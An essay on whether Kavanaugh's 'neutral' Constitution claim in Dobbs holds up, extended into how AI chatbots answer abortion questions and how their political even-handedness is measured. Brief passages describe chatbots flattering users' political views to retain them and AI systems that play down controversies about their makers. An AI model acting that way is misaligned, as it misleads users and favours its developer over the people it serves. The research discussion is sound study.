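In *Is The Constitution is Neutral on Abortion?*, Balkin (2022) asks law students what baseline Kavanaugh was using, and whether "the Constitution is neutral" is just another way of saying that it contains no right to abortion.

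A dispute over a garden shows why the baseline matters. Suppose Ruth says the garden belongs to her, and her neighbours say it is common land. The council says it won't take sides and lets the whole street vote on what to plant. If the garden is common land, this is a sensible way to decide. If it belongs to Ruth, the council has taken it from her by letting others decide, even if they vote for the plants she wanted. The council can call the vote neutral only if it has first decided that the garden isn't hers.

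If a woman has a right to end her pregnancy, a court that lets voters decide whether to permit abortion has denied that right, even in states where they vote to permit it. If the foetus has a right to life, that court has denied the foetus's right instead, and so has a court that lets the woman decide. Leaving the decision to voters or to the woman is neutral between the two sides only if neither the woman nor the foetus has a right that settles the matter. Many people on both sides reject that assumption, and those who accept it may still disagree about whether the woman or the voters should decide.

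None of the obvious baselines avoids the problem. *Dobbs* took a national right away from one side if the baseline is 2021, but restored the position before *Roe* if the baseline is 1972. A baseline with no abortion laws would leave abortion legal, which is what one side wants. Anyone who chooses a baseline has to defend it, and that requires taking a position on who has a right to what.

Balkin uses another example to show that courts cannot avoid the subject by leaving it to legislators. Suppose a state bans abortion even when the woman will die without it. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in *Roe*, had little doubt that such a law would be unconstitutional. If judges strike it down, they put the woman's life above the state's view of the foetus, and if they uphold it, they let the state put that view above her life. Balkin asks which ruling would be neutral in Kavanaugh's sense, and it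 is hard to see how either could be.

He also imagines that Missouri declares foetuses to be citizens from conception and treats a pregnant woman's trip to an Illinois clinic as a kind of kidnapping. Kavanaugh had said the Constitution protects her right to travel. But the text does not expressly mention that right either, and Missouri would argue that the trip ends the life of one of its citizens. To rule for the woman, a court would have to decide that Missouri cannot treat the foetus as a citizen for this purpose.

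By late 2026, state laws ranged from bans to no time limit at all, much as Kavanaugh expected. This supports his claim that the Court had not chosen a policy for the country. But it shows equal treatment of states, whereas the dispute is about the treatment of women and foetuses. Giving Idaho and Nevada the same powers does not help a woman in Idaho who wants an abortion or a foetus in Nevada. Even that equality is not guaranteed, because Kavanaugh also left Congress free to act, and the dissenters warned that it could impose a national ban.

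The issue also remains in the courts, as the Wyoming ruling against the state's restrictions shows. This does not contradict Kavanaugh, because he was writing about the federal constitution and state judges interpret their own. But those judges still have to decide whether a woman has a right that a legislature must respect, and they can't answer that question by saying they are neutral.

Kavanaugh could have made most of his argument without the word "neutral". He believed the Constitution gives neither women nor foetuses a right concerning abortion, and that judges should not create one. Lawyers can debate that using the text, earlier cases and history. Calling the result neutral suggests that nobody lost anything they were entitled to, which both sides have reasons to deny.

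## Decide how an AI system should answer

A court can leave abortion to the voters, but a chatbot has to respond to anyone who asks about it, even if only by refusing to answer. The company that builds the chatbot therefore has to decide whose values it should follow when people disagree, and then what it should say to a particular person. A company could make the first decision fairly and still produce a chatbot that lectures people on one side and indulges those on the other.

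### Whose values?

Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting AI systems to act on the right goals or values. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that the main difficulty is finding principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than finding the true moral theory. Even if a company found the true theory, it couldn't prove it to everybody else, because careful people go on disagreeing about morality, as Rawls observed. If the company built the theory into a system that millions of people use, it would be imposing its values on those who reject them. Letting the system learn values from human behaviour wouldn't solve this, since someone would have to choose whose behaviour to learn from. Gabriel suggested three ways for developers to find fair principles.

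Developers could start from principles that people already share, even if for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate was human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Human rights give a system good grounds for refusing to help a torturer. They help much less with abortion, because one side appeals to the right to life and the other to a woman's rights over her own body.

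Developers could also ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested a version of this in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who didn't know their position chose principles favouring the worst-off more often than people who knew it, and were more likely to endorse those principles on reflection. The researchers attribute this to greater concern for fairness, not to politics or attitudes to risk. The result is encouraging for deciding whom an AI system should help first. But applying the method to abortion requires deciding whether the people behind the veil might turn out to be foetuses, which largely determines what they will choose.

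Finally, Gabriel suggested combining people's views by voting, discussion or some other social choice procedure. Given Arrow's theorem, he didn't expect a perfect rule, but he thought a vote could give principles an authority that good arguments alone do not.

All three methods work better when people are choosing rules for the chatbot rather than a position on abortion. People on either side, even those certain of their view, may want a chatbot to describe both views accurately because they can't count on the company that runs it to agree with them.

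### Claims on an AI system

Gabriel developed his argument with the philosopher Geoff Keeling in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which treats alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". They think two popular goals for AI systems are incomplete. One is to follow human intentions, and the other is to be helpful, honest and harmless, as *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) sets out. Gabriel and Keeling think these goals give too little guidance to systems that work in many settings and affect several people at once. They also think the usual justification for the goals is the wrong kind, because it ignores the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects.

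Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write messages that will wear down his pregnant girlfriend until she agrees to an abortion. A system that only follows its user's intentions will write them, although she has far more at stake than he does. A harmless system would presumably refuse. Now suppose a woman asks how to get abortion pills. An opponent of abortion thinks that helping her harms the foetus, and a supporter thinks that refusing harms her, so telling the system to be harmless does not settle how it should answer. *A General Language Assistant* defines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in relation to a chosen group of humans, so someone must first decide whether the foetus belongs to that group. The paper calls its account "still vague" and leaves open whether a system should go by people's preferences, their wellbeing or an ethical ranking.

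Gabriel and Keeling would instead align systems with principles chosen through a fair process. This is an improvement because it gives the girlfriend standing to object. But the difficulty about the pills remains, because the people running the process would still have to decide whether anyone should represent the foetus.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes alignment as a relationship among the AI system, its user, its developer and society, and counts a system as misaligned if it favours one of them to the detriment of another. A chatbot that flatters a man's opinions on abortion so that he keeps paying for it favours the developer over the user. If it writes a thousand letters to a legislator for him under invented names, it favours the user over society. People on either side of the abortion dispute can object to both practices.

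### Should chance play a part?

Claims can also differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel and on Broome's theory, argues that treating such claims fairly requires some randomness in AI systems' decisions. The argument depends on how widely a system is used. An applicant turned down under one bank's peculiar loan rule can try another bank, but if every bank uses the same system, it may reject the same person everywhere.

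Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, applies Broome's theory to cut-off scores. If a bank lends to everyone who scores at least 70, an applicant with 70 gets the whole loan and an applicant with 69 gets nothing, although their claims are almost equal. Vredenburgh argues that a lottery would sometimes be fairer, particularly where the cut-off is arbitrary and many institutions use it. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) makes a similar case for weighted lotteries.

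This proposal is reasonable for loans and other things that not everyone can have, but moral arguments are not scarce in that way, since one answer can contain both sides. If a chatbot argued against abortion to 40% of its users and for it to 60%, it would match some country's opinion polls, but each user would hear only one side. A developer can still use chance in a smaller way, by randomising which view comes first in a summary.

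### LaCroix's objection

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that alignment is mainly a question of governance. The argument borrows from economics, where a "principal", such as an employer, delegates work to an "agent". Delegation can go wrong because the agent has the wrong objective, the principal can't see what the agent is doing, or several principals want different things. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others.

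A chatbot that answers questions about abortion could have all three problems. Its developer might reward answers that look balanced, which would teach it to add "on the other hand" without being fair. Users see only their own conversations, so they can't tell whether it treats their opponents better. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights may also want different answers. LaCroix thinks that values shared by all of humanity would be too vague to guide a system, and expects the problem to grow as systems become more general and affect more people. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that, and he wants institutions in which people can keep contesting the answer.

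LaCroix and Gabriel disagree less than this suggests, because running a fair process is a form of governance. LaCroix is right that choosing good principles once is not enough, but an institution that hears complaints about a chatbot also needs principles to tell good complaints from bad ones.

In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, training on human ratings and writing a constitution for an AI system all fall short on disputed moral questions. None of these methods gives people enough reason to believe the system's answer, or gives its developer the political authority to act on it. They compare AI systems with public health officials and car designers, whom nobody elects. People accept the decisions of these officials and designers because democratic institutions oversee them indirectly and because they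 can give reasons that others can challenge. A chatbot's developer could at least give such reasons, by publishing the chatbot's rules and explaining its answers.

### A question with a factual answer

The easiest question for a chatbot to answer is "What is the legal limit here?", because it has a correct answer once the user's location is clear. In London, a complete answer gives both the 24-week limit for doctors and the 2026 change for women who end their own pregnancies. Mentioning only the change would repeat SPUC's overstatement.

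The information may also be out of date. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, explains in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that Claude learns from a fixed set of data and doesn't automatically know about later events, although it can search the web. Abortion laws change often, so a developer should have the system look up the current law.

A user who asks how many weeks into pregnancy abortion is legal where she lives doesn't need a summary of the moral debate. The answer should depend on her location but not her politics, so two users in the same place should get the same number of weeks, without a sermon, even if one writes "unborn baby" and the other writes "my right to choose". Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this "uniform neutrality", meaning that the system responds consistently whoever is asking.

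Presenting two sides can be a mistake even on moral questions. Few people would think it fair, for example, to list the advantages of slavery, which the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibits. Fisher and colleagues warn against "both-sidesism", which gives a weak position the same standing as a strong one. They asked several chatbots about statements based on the Declaration, expecting direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, surveyed different viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time.

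### A request for one side

Someone who types "Write the strongest case against abortion" is asking for an argument, not the chatbot's own view. They may be preparing for a debate, or may support abortion rights and want to understand the opposing arguments. If the chatbot refuses this request but agrees to write the case for abortion rights, opponents of abortion have an obvious reason to complain. If it refuses both requests, it treats the sides equally but doesn't help the people who asked.

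The better policy is to argue whichever side the user asks for, and to do it well. Opponents of abortion should recognise the case against it as their own. An essay that relied only on scripture would leave out the secular argument that a foetus is the same individual as the later newborn, and that its size and dependence don't make killing it acceptable. The case against abortion should also answer Thomson's violinist thought experiment. A case for abortion rights should do more than repeat "my body, my choice" and explain why a right to life might not include a right to use someone else's body.

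Caveats can make this policy unfair. Suppose the chatbot ends its case against abortion with three paragraphs of rebuttal but adds none to its case for abortion rights. Each essay might look responsible on its own, so the developer has to compare them to notice the problem. A short note that the essay argues one side would be enough, as long as both essays include it.

The most serious objection to arguing on request is that people can use the results to manipulate others. Thousands of messages that each play on a particular voter's fears are much more worrying than a student's essay. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, prohibited help with "targeted manipulation of political views" in its February 2025 rules, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A developer can prohibit such campaigns for both sides and still let the chatbot write essays.

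### "Is abortion wrong?"

The other ways to answer this request all have drawbacks. The chatbot could decline, which Fisher and colleagues say is easy to understand and keeps the system from producing a biased answer. But refusal frustrates people, and it gives no help to someone who is pregnant and trying to decide what to do. A vague reply that defines abortion and calls it a sensitive topic is hardly better.

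If the chatbot summarises the main positions, the user at least learns something. A good summary explains the questions she would have to decide, such as whether a foetus has the same right to life as a newborn, and whether that right would include the use of a woman's body. Setting a pro-life slogan beside a pro-choice one does not do this. The summary should also say that some people think abortion is wrong but should be legal, as Mario Cuomo did. Such an answer can be long, and no summary can include every view, so the developer still has to judge which ones are reasonable enough to mention.

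The chatbot could instead give an opinion. People often want one, and they can argue with it. An open opinion may also be more honest than a seemingly balanced answer whose wording favours one side. But a chatbot could give the same opinion on abortion to millions of people, whereas a friend who gives theirs influences only one. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when they knew about the bias. This is a good reason for a chatbot not to give its opinion on abortion, but it wouldn't justify refusing to say that slavery is wrong.

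The last option is to agree with the user. Fisher and colleagues call this "reflective neutrality", since the system mirrors everyone's views in the same way. It is even-handed in that a conservative and a liberal both get the agreement they want, and many people would enjoy it. But treating users alike in this way is not enough to make the answers fair, because neither user hears the other side.

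### An angry message

Suppose a user writes, "My state just voted to let people murder babies and nobody cares." The user asks no question and takes for granted that abortion is the murder of a baby, which is what the two sides dispute. The chatbot would endorse one side if it agreed that the voters had legalised murder, and the other if it replied that abortion isn't murder because a foetus isn't a baby. A balanced lecture would avoid taking a side but would be an odd reply to someone who is upset.

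The chatbot could say that the result must be distressing for someone who believes abortion kills a child, and then ask what she would like to know or do. It should correct her if she has misunderstood what the measure permits. A developer can check this policy by testing a message from the opposing side. A user who writes that religious fanatics have just voted to let women die should get the same sympathy, and the chatbot should also correct her if she has the facts wrong.

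*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an October 2025 news article, reports that OpenAI tests whether its models amplify a user's charged political language, express their own political opinions, or cover disputed topics one-sidedly. The article objects that the company never defines "bias". This criticism is fair, but a company can recognise and discourage these three habits without a complete definition.

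The chatbot also has to choose its own words, and many of the usual ones belong to a side:

| Opponents of abortion often say | Supporters of abortion rights often say | A plainer description |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat law | Extreme abortion ban | A ban on most abortions after about six weeks |
| Late-term abortion | Abortion later in pregnancy | Abortion at 30 weeks, or whatever the stage is |
| Abortionist | Abortion provider | A doctor who performs abortions |
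| Unborn child | Foetus | None that both sides would accept |

The last row has no good solution. "Foetus" is the ordinary medical word, which is a reason to use it, but many opponents of abortion think it makes the victim sound less human. If a user asks for an essay arguing one side, the chatbot can reasonably use that side's vocabulary.

### The developers' published rules

Anthropic's rules are close to the policies above. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants people of every political leaning to have good reason to trust Claude and think it fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms where possible and not volunteer political opinions. It should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and make the best case for "most viewpoints" when asked. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025),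 Anthropic adds that Claude should describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support.

The same post lists traits that Anthropic has rewarded in training. One mentions abortion rights and has Claude discuss different perspectives on such subjects without taking sides. Another has Claude avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". This is hard to reconcile with the promise to make the best case for a view, since a strong case against abortion might well change somebody's mind. Anthropic presumably doesn't count a requested argument as undue influence, but a system trained on this trait could learn to write weak essays.

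*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how its models behave. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told ChatGPT to "assume an objective point of view". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, this meant "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". The rule did not require balance on every question. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks whether Black lives matter and the model simply says yes. Another rule on Mowshowitz's list had the model present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, which covers the request for a case against abortion.

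Both companies let customers change many of these defaults. Anthropic says businesses building on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. OpenAI writes in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that users and developers can override most of its guidelines. A pro-life charity could therefore build a chatbot that argues against abortion, and an abortion-rights group could build one that argues the other side. That seems fair if both groups have the same freedom and their users know whose chatbot they are using. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that OpenAI bars developers from presenting a chatbot as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda.

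Other companies have made broader promises. Meta said in 2025 that it wanted its Llama models to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue", as Hagendorff (2025) notes in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. Hagendorff also describes xAI's effort to position its chatbot, Grok, as an "anti-woke" alternative. The people whose bias Grok is meant to counter probably won't see it as neutral.

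Published rules make it easier to hold a company to account, but they leave a lot undecided, such as which viewpoints fall outside Anthropic's "most" and which sources OpenAI should consider "reliable". A bishop is a reliable source on Catholic teaching, but people disagree about whether he is also one on the moral status of a foetus. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the people who rate a model's answers during training with judges, because both have to apply abstract principles that conflict. It argues that the raters have too much discretion and that nobody examines how they use it.

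The companies also have their own interests. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, praises Anthropic's constitution for its openness, including about generally putting the company's interests ahead of users'. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) finds that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them, so a chatbot that is fair about abortion could still favour its maker.

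### The US government's requirement

In July 2025 a White House order required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI (*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, 2026). The order applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It tells developers not to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them. A model could still write the case against abortion for an official who requested it. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts.

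The order is mostly about what Patten calls neutral reasons, since it prohibits intentional bias. It doesn't cover a model that unintentionally favours one side because of its training data. Intentions are also hard to prove. The order's own neutrality is questionable too, because its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which is mainly a cause of the left, and it gives no example from the right.

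### Should a system aim at neutrality at all?

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible. The midpoint between left and right isn't neutral, because a moderate position is also a political position. Doing nothing tends to help whichever side is stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. AI systems have further problems, because the people who write their training data and rate their answers have opinions of their own, and because a system that is neutral on average may still give a particular user a biased answer.

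But Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in thinking that neutrality is a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to approximate it. A system can refuse to answer, avoid the question, present all reasonable views, or label its answer as biased. Across many conversations, it can treat everyone uniformly or mirror each user, or its developer can publish its biases. Finally, society can have systems with a variety of leanings.

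The last two deserve more attention than they usually get. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label", which would list a system's leanings on different issues and where they might come from. A user could then learn that a chatbot tends to write stronger essays for abortion rights, and allow for it. This would be useful, though the same research on influence suggests that knowing about a bias doesn't fully protect people from it. Variety protects people only if they use more than one system, because a person who uses only the chatbot that already agrees with her will tend to hear her own views confirmed.

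These methods conflict, so a developer can't use them all at once. Fisher and colleagues recommend choosing by context, which suits the four requests. The system would state the legal limit as a plain fact, write a one-sided essay for someone who asks for one, present several views on whether abortion is wrong, and express sympathy for the angry user without agreeing.

Hagendorff thinks aiming for neutrality is a mistake. Developers train models to be harmless and honest. Liberals emphasise avoiding harm and treating people fairly. Authority, loyalty and sanctity matter more to conservatives, and developers don't train models to honour them. Honest models also accept the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines, which the far right is more likely to reject. Hagendorff concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that anyone who objects to this is objecting to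 alignment itself. In his view, real neutrality would mean moral relativism or indifference to harm.

This is a good argument against false balance on facts. A chatbot shouldn't become less accurate about vaccines because accuracy annoys one party more than the other. The argument is much weaker for abortion, where opponents appeal to harm as directly as anyone. They think abortion kills a child, and a system trained to avoid harm can't dismiss that without first deciding that the foetus doesn't count morally. Declining to take sides isn't relativism, since a teacher who keeps her view of abortion from her pupils may be quite sure she is right.

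Hagendorff is right that a developer can't avoid moral judgments altogether. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral". Treating abortion as an open question and slavery as a closed one is a moral judgment. A developer could defend it with Gert's test, since informed and impartial people still disagree about abortion and no longer disagree about slavery. Committed opponents of abortion will reply that abortion belongs with slavery, and committed defenders of abortion rights will say the same of forced pregnancy. Both will argue that a balanced answer is as bad as one about slavery would have been in 1850. The developer can't satisfy both sides, but each would probably object even more to a chatbot that took the other's view.

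## Measure whether an AI system's answers are even-handed

A company can publish sensible rules for its chatbot without knowing whether the chatbot follows them. Reading a few answers about abortion isn't enough to find out, because a lopsided answer can look reasonable on its own. Researchers have tried three kinds of test: comparing how well a chatbot helps people who make opposed requests, asking people on both sides what they think of the same answer, and measuring where a chatbot's neutral writing falls between the arguments it writes for each side.

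### Opposed requests in pairs

A tester can ask a chatbot for a persuasive essay in favour of legal abortion and, separately, for one against it. The chatbot is even-handed if it helps equally well with both, but not if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Anthropic published an automated version of this test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests were for essays, arguments, stories, jokes, research evidence or the model's own opinion.

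Anthropic used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade the answers. It graded even-handedness by whether both answers had similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considered the differences among the top four very small. Most of these companies have since released newer models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

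The grader also recorded how often a model refused a request and how often it acknowledged opposing views. Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Llama 4 in 31%, but the higher rate is not clearly better. Someone who asked for the strongest case against abortion may not want a paragraph of opposing arguments, and a model that adds one to every essay will score higher while doing less of what people asked.

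Anthropic's scores have risen a little since then. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on an automated news site, reports that Anthropic announced scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October. The site could not find out how many pairs Anthropic used, which model graded them, or how much the score might vary by chance.

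The Stochastic Parrot also ran 36 pairs of its own through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a grader from outside Anthropic judged the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. That is consistent with Anthropic's figure but can't confirm it, because a model that treats only 95% of pairs evenly would still score 36 out of 36 about one time in six. When the site repeated some of the requests, it found stronger signs of uneven treatment in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than in the one Claude pair it retested.

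### What a high score can hide

The 2025 test had an average of nine pairs per topic. Anthropic gave every pair equal weight, so a model that failed all nine on abortion and passed everything else would still score 99.3%. Anthropic acknowledged that an ideal test might give more weight to the topics the public cares about most. Judging how a chatbot handles abortion requires its results on that topic, and nine pairs would be too few to support much of a conclusion.

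The comparison between companies was also imperfect. Anthropic tested its own models with a system prompt (instructions a model receives before the user's first message) that told them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic said that these prompts can make an appreciable difference, so part of the gap between GPT-5 and Claude may come from the prompt rather than the models.

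The test covered single replies to short requests, mostly about American politics. A chatbot that writes equally good essays for both sides might still gradually start agreeing with the user over a long conversation. The requests may also differ from what people usually ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, with people following the news, for instance, or researching policies and candidates. About 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. A test made up largely of requests to argue one side is weaker evidence of how a chatbot explains the news to someone who hasn't taken a side.

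A high score also doesn't show that a chatbot is right to treat two requests alike, since a model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against slavery would score very well.

### When the graders disagree

Graders may disagree about whether two essays are equally good, so Anthropic had other models grade some of the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had graded. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was 85%.

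These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Agreement of 92% is a real improvement on that, but graders could still often disagree about the pairs that matter, which are the ones that might fail.

Models may also agree with each other more than people do because they share biases. If two models both give higher scores to arguments written in calm, well-organised prose, they will agree about many essays and may be wrong about the same ones. Human graders may disagree more because some notice weaknesses in the case for their own side that others miss.

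An appendix to Anthropic's results shows what the two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed about. On a sample of 250 prompts, they differed most over Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one answer was polite but never did what the user asked. For example, it might only say that the issue is complex and that people have different views. In others, both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive.

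Claude's standard is better for requests like these. If a chatbot writes one student an essay defending abortion rights and tells another that abortion is a sensitive subject, only the first student gets an essay. But Llama 4's low score depends partly on the choice of that standard.

*Clash of Languages*, a later paper by Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), found an even larger difference between graders. Three models from different companies graded the same pairs of passages, and the share they judged even-handed ranged from about 86% to 97%. That range is much wider than the gap between most of the models in Anthropic's 2025 results, so a model that scores 95% with one grader could be more even-handed than a model that scores 97% with another. But the three graders agreed on which topics had the most uneven answers, which suggests that this kind of test is more reliable for finding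 problems than for ranking companies.

### Asking both sides

A developer could instead let people on both sides judge the answers. Stray and colleagues tried this in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, with 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed issues, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty. For each of four randomly assigned issues, each participant stated their own position, read one answer, and rated it without knowing which model had written it.

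The questions came mostly from Reddit posts. Some were neutral, such as whether abortion should be legal, and others were angry or took a side for granted. The researchers collected the default answers of five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. They also had GPT-5.4 write an answer arguing each side, then condense the two into a balanced answer of at most 150 words. The balanced answer had a short opening, equally long paragraphs for the two sides, and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. The conservative argument came first for half the questions on each issue, and the liberal one for the other half.

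Participants said how far they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers turned the replies into scores from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with 0.5 for neither. A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average reply fell between "neither" and "agree", nearer to "agree", not that 68% of people approved.

Their definition of a neutral answer has two parts. The first is the Pareto frontier, which applies the idea behind the Pareto principle to approval. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's.

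The other part is balance. Of the answers on the frontier, the neutral one is the answer that the two sides approve most equally. The researchers call this maximum equal approval. If s₁(y) and s₂(y) are the two sides' approval of an answer y, and P is the set of answers on the frontier, the neutral answer y* is

y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

where "arg min" means the answer that makes the difference as small as possible.

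### A worked example

These are the average scores across all 20 issues for four of the eight kinds of answer. "Conservative side" means the people who took the more conservative position on the issue, whatever they called themselves.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
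| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The one-sided answer is on the frontier because it scores highest in the table with conservatives, and the GPT default is on it because it scores highest with liberals. The balanced answer is also on the frontier because it scores higher than the one-sided answer with liberals and higher than the GPT default with conservatives. Grok's answer is not on the frontier, since replacing it with the balanced answer would raise conservative approval from 0.60 to 0.68 and liberal approval from 0.61 to 0.69.

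The balanced answer wins because it has the smallest difference of the three remaining answers. The difference for Grok's answer was just as small, but only because both sides liked it less. Scoring on the difference alone would have given the two answers the same mark, and would have given a perfect mark to an answer that both sides hated equally.

When the researchers applied the definition to each issue separately, the balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and had maximum equal approval on 12. Grok's default answer was on the frontier for only one. Every issue, including abortion, had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, although people found it harder to agree on answers about abortion and healthcare than about most other issues.

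In theory, only one answer, or one group of equally good answers, can be on the frontier and have equal approval from both sides. If one answer scored 0.60 with both sides and another scored 0.65 with both, the 0.60 answer would not be on the frontier. The researchers tested eight answers to each question, so the best answer may be one that nobody wrote. They got similar results with two other measures of balance, the ratio of the two scores and the lower of the two.

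However, equal approval can require a large loss for one side in return for a tiny gain for the other. Suppose one answer scores 0.60 with both sides and another scores 0.59 with conservatives and 0.80 with liberals. Both are on the frontier, and maximum equal approval selects the first, which scores 0.01 higher with conservatives but 0.20 lower with liberals. A developer could reasonably prefer the second, and the researchers accept that other measures of balance may suit some cases better.

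Feminists might object to equality for a different reason. MacKinnon has argued that when one group has power over another, formally equal treatment tends to preserve the existing order. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, that favouring either side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about who has the power. People disagree about this in the abortion dispute, where each side believes it speaks for the weaker party.

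### Can a developer correct a lean?

On average, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama all got more approval from liberals than from conservatives. The difference was largest for GPT and almost zero for Grok. But the results varied by issue. Most of the models' default answers got more approval from conservatives on school vouchers, and Grok's got more from liberals on abortion and more from conservatives on deportation.

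Hagendorff thinks harmless and honest models must lean left, so he would expect most models to do so. An experiment by Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, gives a reason to doubt this. They turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 standards against which another model could score answers, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty or argues for a liberal position. They then used a weighted sum of the scores to choose which answers to train three smaller models on.

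When Gaebler and colleagues gave more weight to conservative arguments and less to liberal ones, all three models moved towards conservative positions, even on topics left out of the training. The change had little effect on how harmful the answers were, so a developer can adjust a model's lean without making it much more harmful. However, the researchers say that their method can't determine which lean to choose. They also measured lean by having a model predict which Americans would like an answer more, and its predictions may differ from what those Americans would say.

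### The abortion result

On average, people on both sides approved of the balanced answer nearly as much as of an answer that argued their own side, with a drop of less than 10%. But on abortion, approval fell by 26% among conservatives, defined here as people who thought abortion should be illegal in all or most cases. The study's other notable drop was 14%, among liberals, on moving money from the police to social services.

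Stray and colleagues say the balanced answers were not biased, because they always gave each side one paragraph. They think these large losses came from people who disapproved of including the other side at all. That would fit the committed opponents who put abortion in the same category as slavery.

But two paragraphs of the same length can differ in strength. GPT-5.4 wrote both, and it may have made a weaker case against abortion than opponents of abortion would have made. The closing sentence may also have annoyed them, since someone who thinks abortion kills a child probably doesn't see it as a matter of trade-offs. The researchers could test this second explanation by showing opponents only the paragraph written for their side. If they approve of it as much as of the full one-sided answer, the second explanation is probably right.

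The exact size of the loss is uncertain too. The participants rated 29,736 answers, or about 186 for each kind of answer on each issue, so the abortion figure probably compares two groups of around a hundred opponents or fewer. A loss of 26% is probably too large to be due entirely to chance, but a repeat of the study could easily produce a figure of 20% or 30%.

### What does "fair" measure?

Participants also said whether they agreed that "This AI response is fair". The results cast doubt on measuring fairness by asking people about it. Replies to this statement correlated strongly with replies about approval. Average fairness ratings were at most 2% lower for balanced answers than for one-sided answers that people agreed with, so people thought an answer that argued only their own side was at least as fair as one that gave both.

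The researchers conclude that all their questions measure roughly the same thing, which they call "ideologically-motivated approval". They point out the same pattern in studies of news, where readers who think an article is accurate also tend to think it is fair, complete and honest.

The study's design may explain some of this. Each participant saw one answer on each issue, so nobody could compare how the model treated the two sides, and a complaint of unfairness needs that comparison. Some may also have taken "fair" to mean "reasonable", as in "fair point". Someone who reads a sensible argument against abortion can call it fair in that sense without thinking that it covers the whole dispute.

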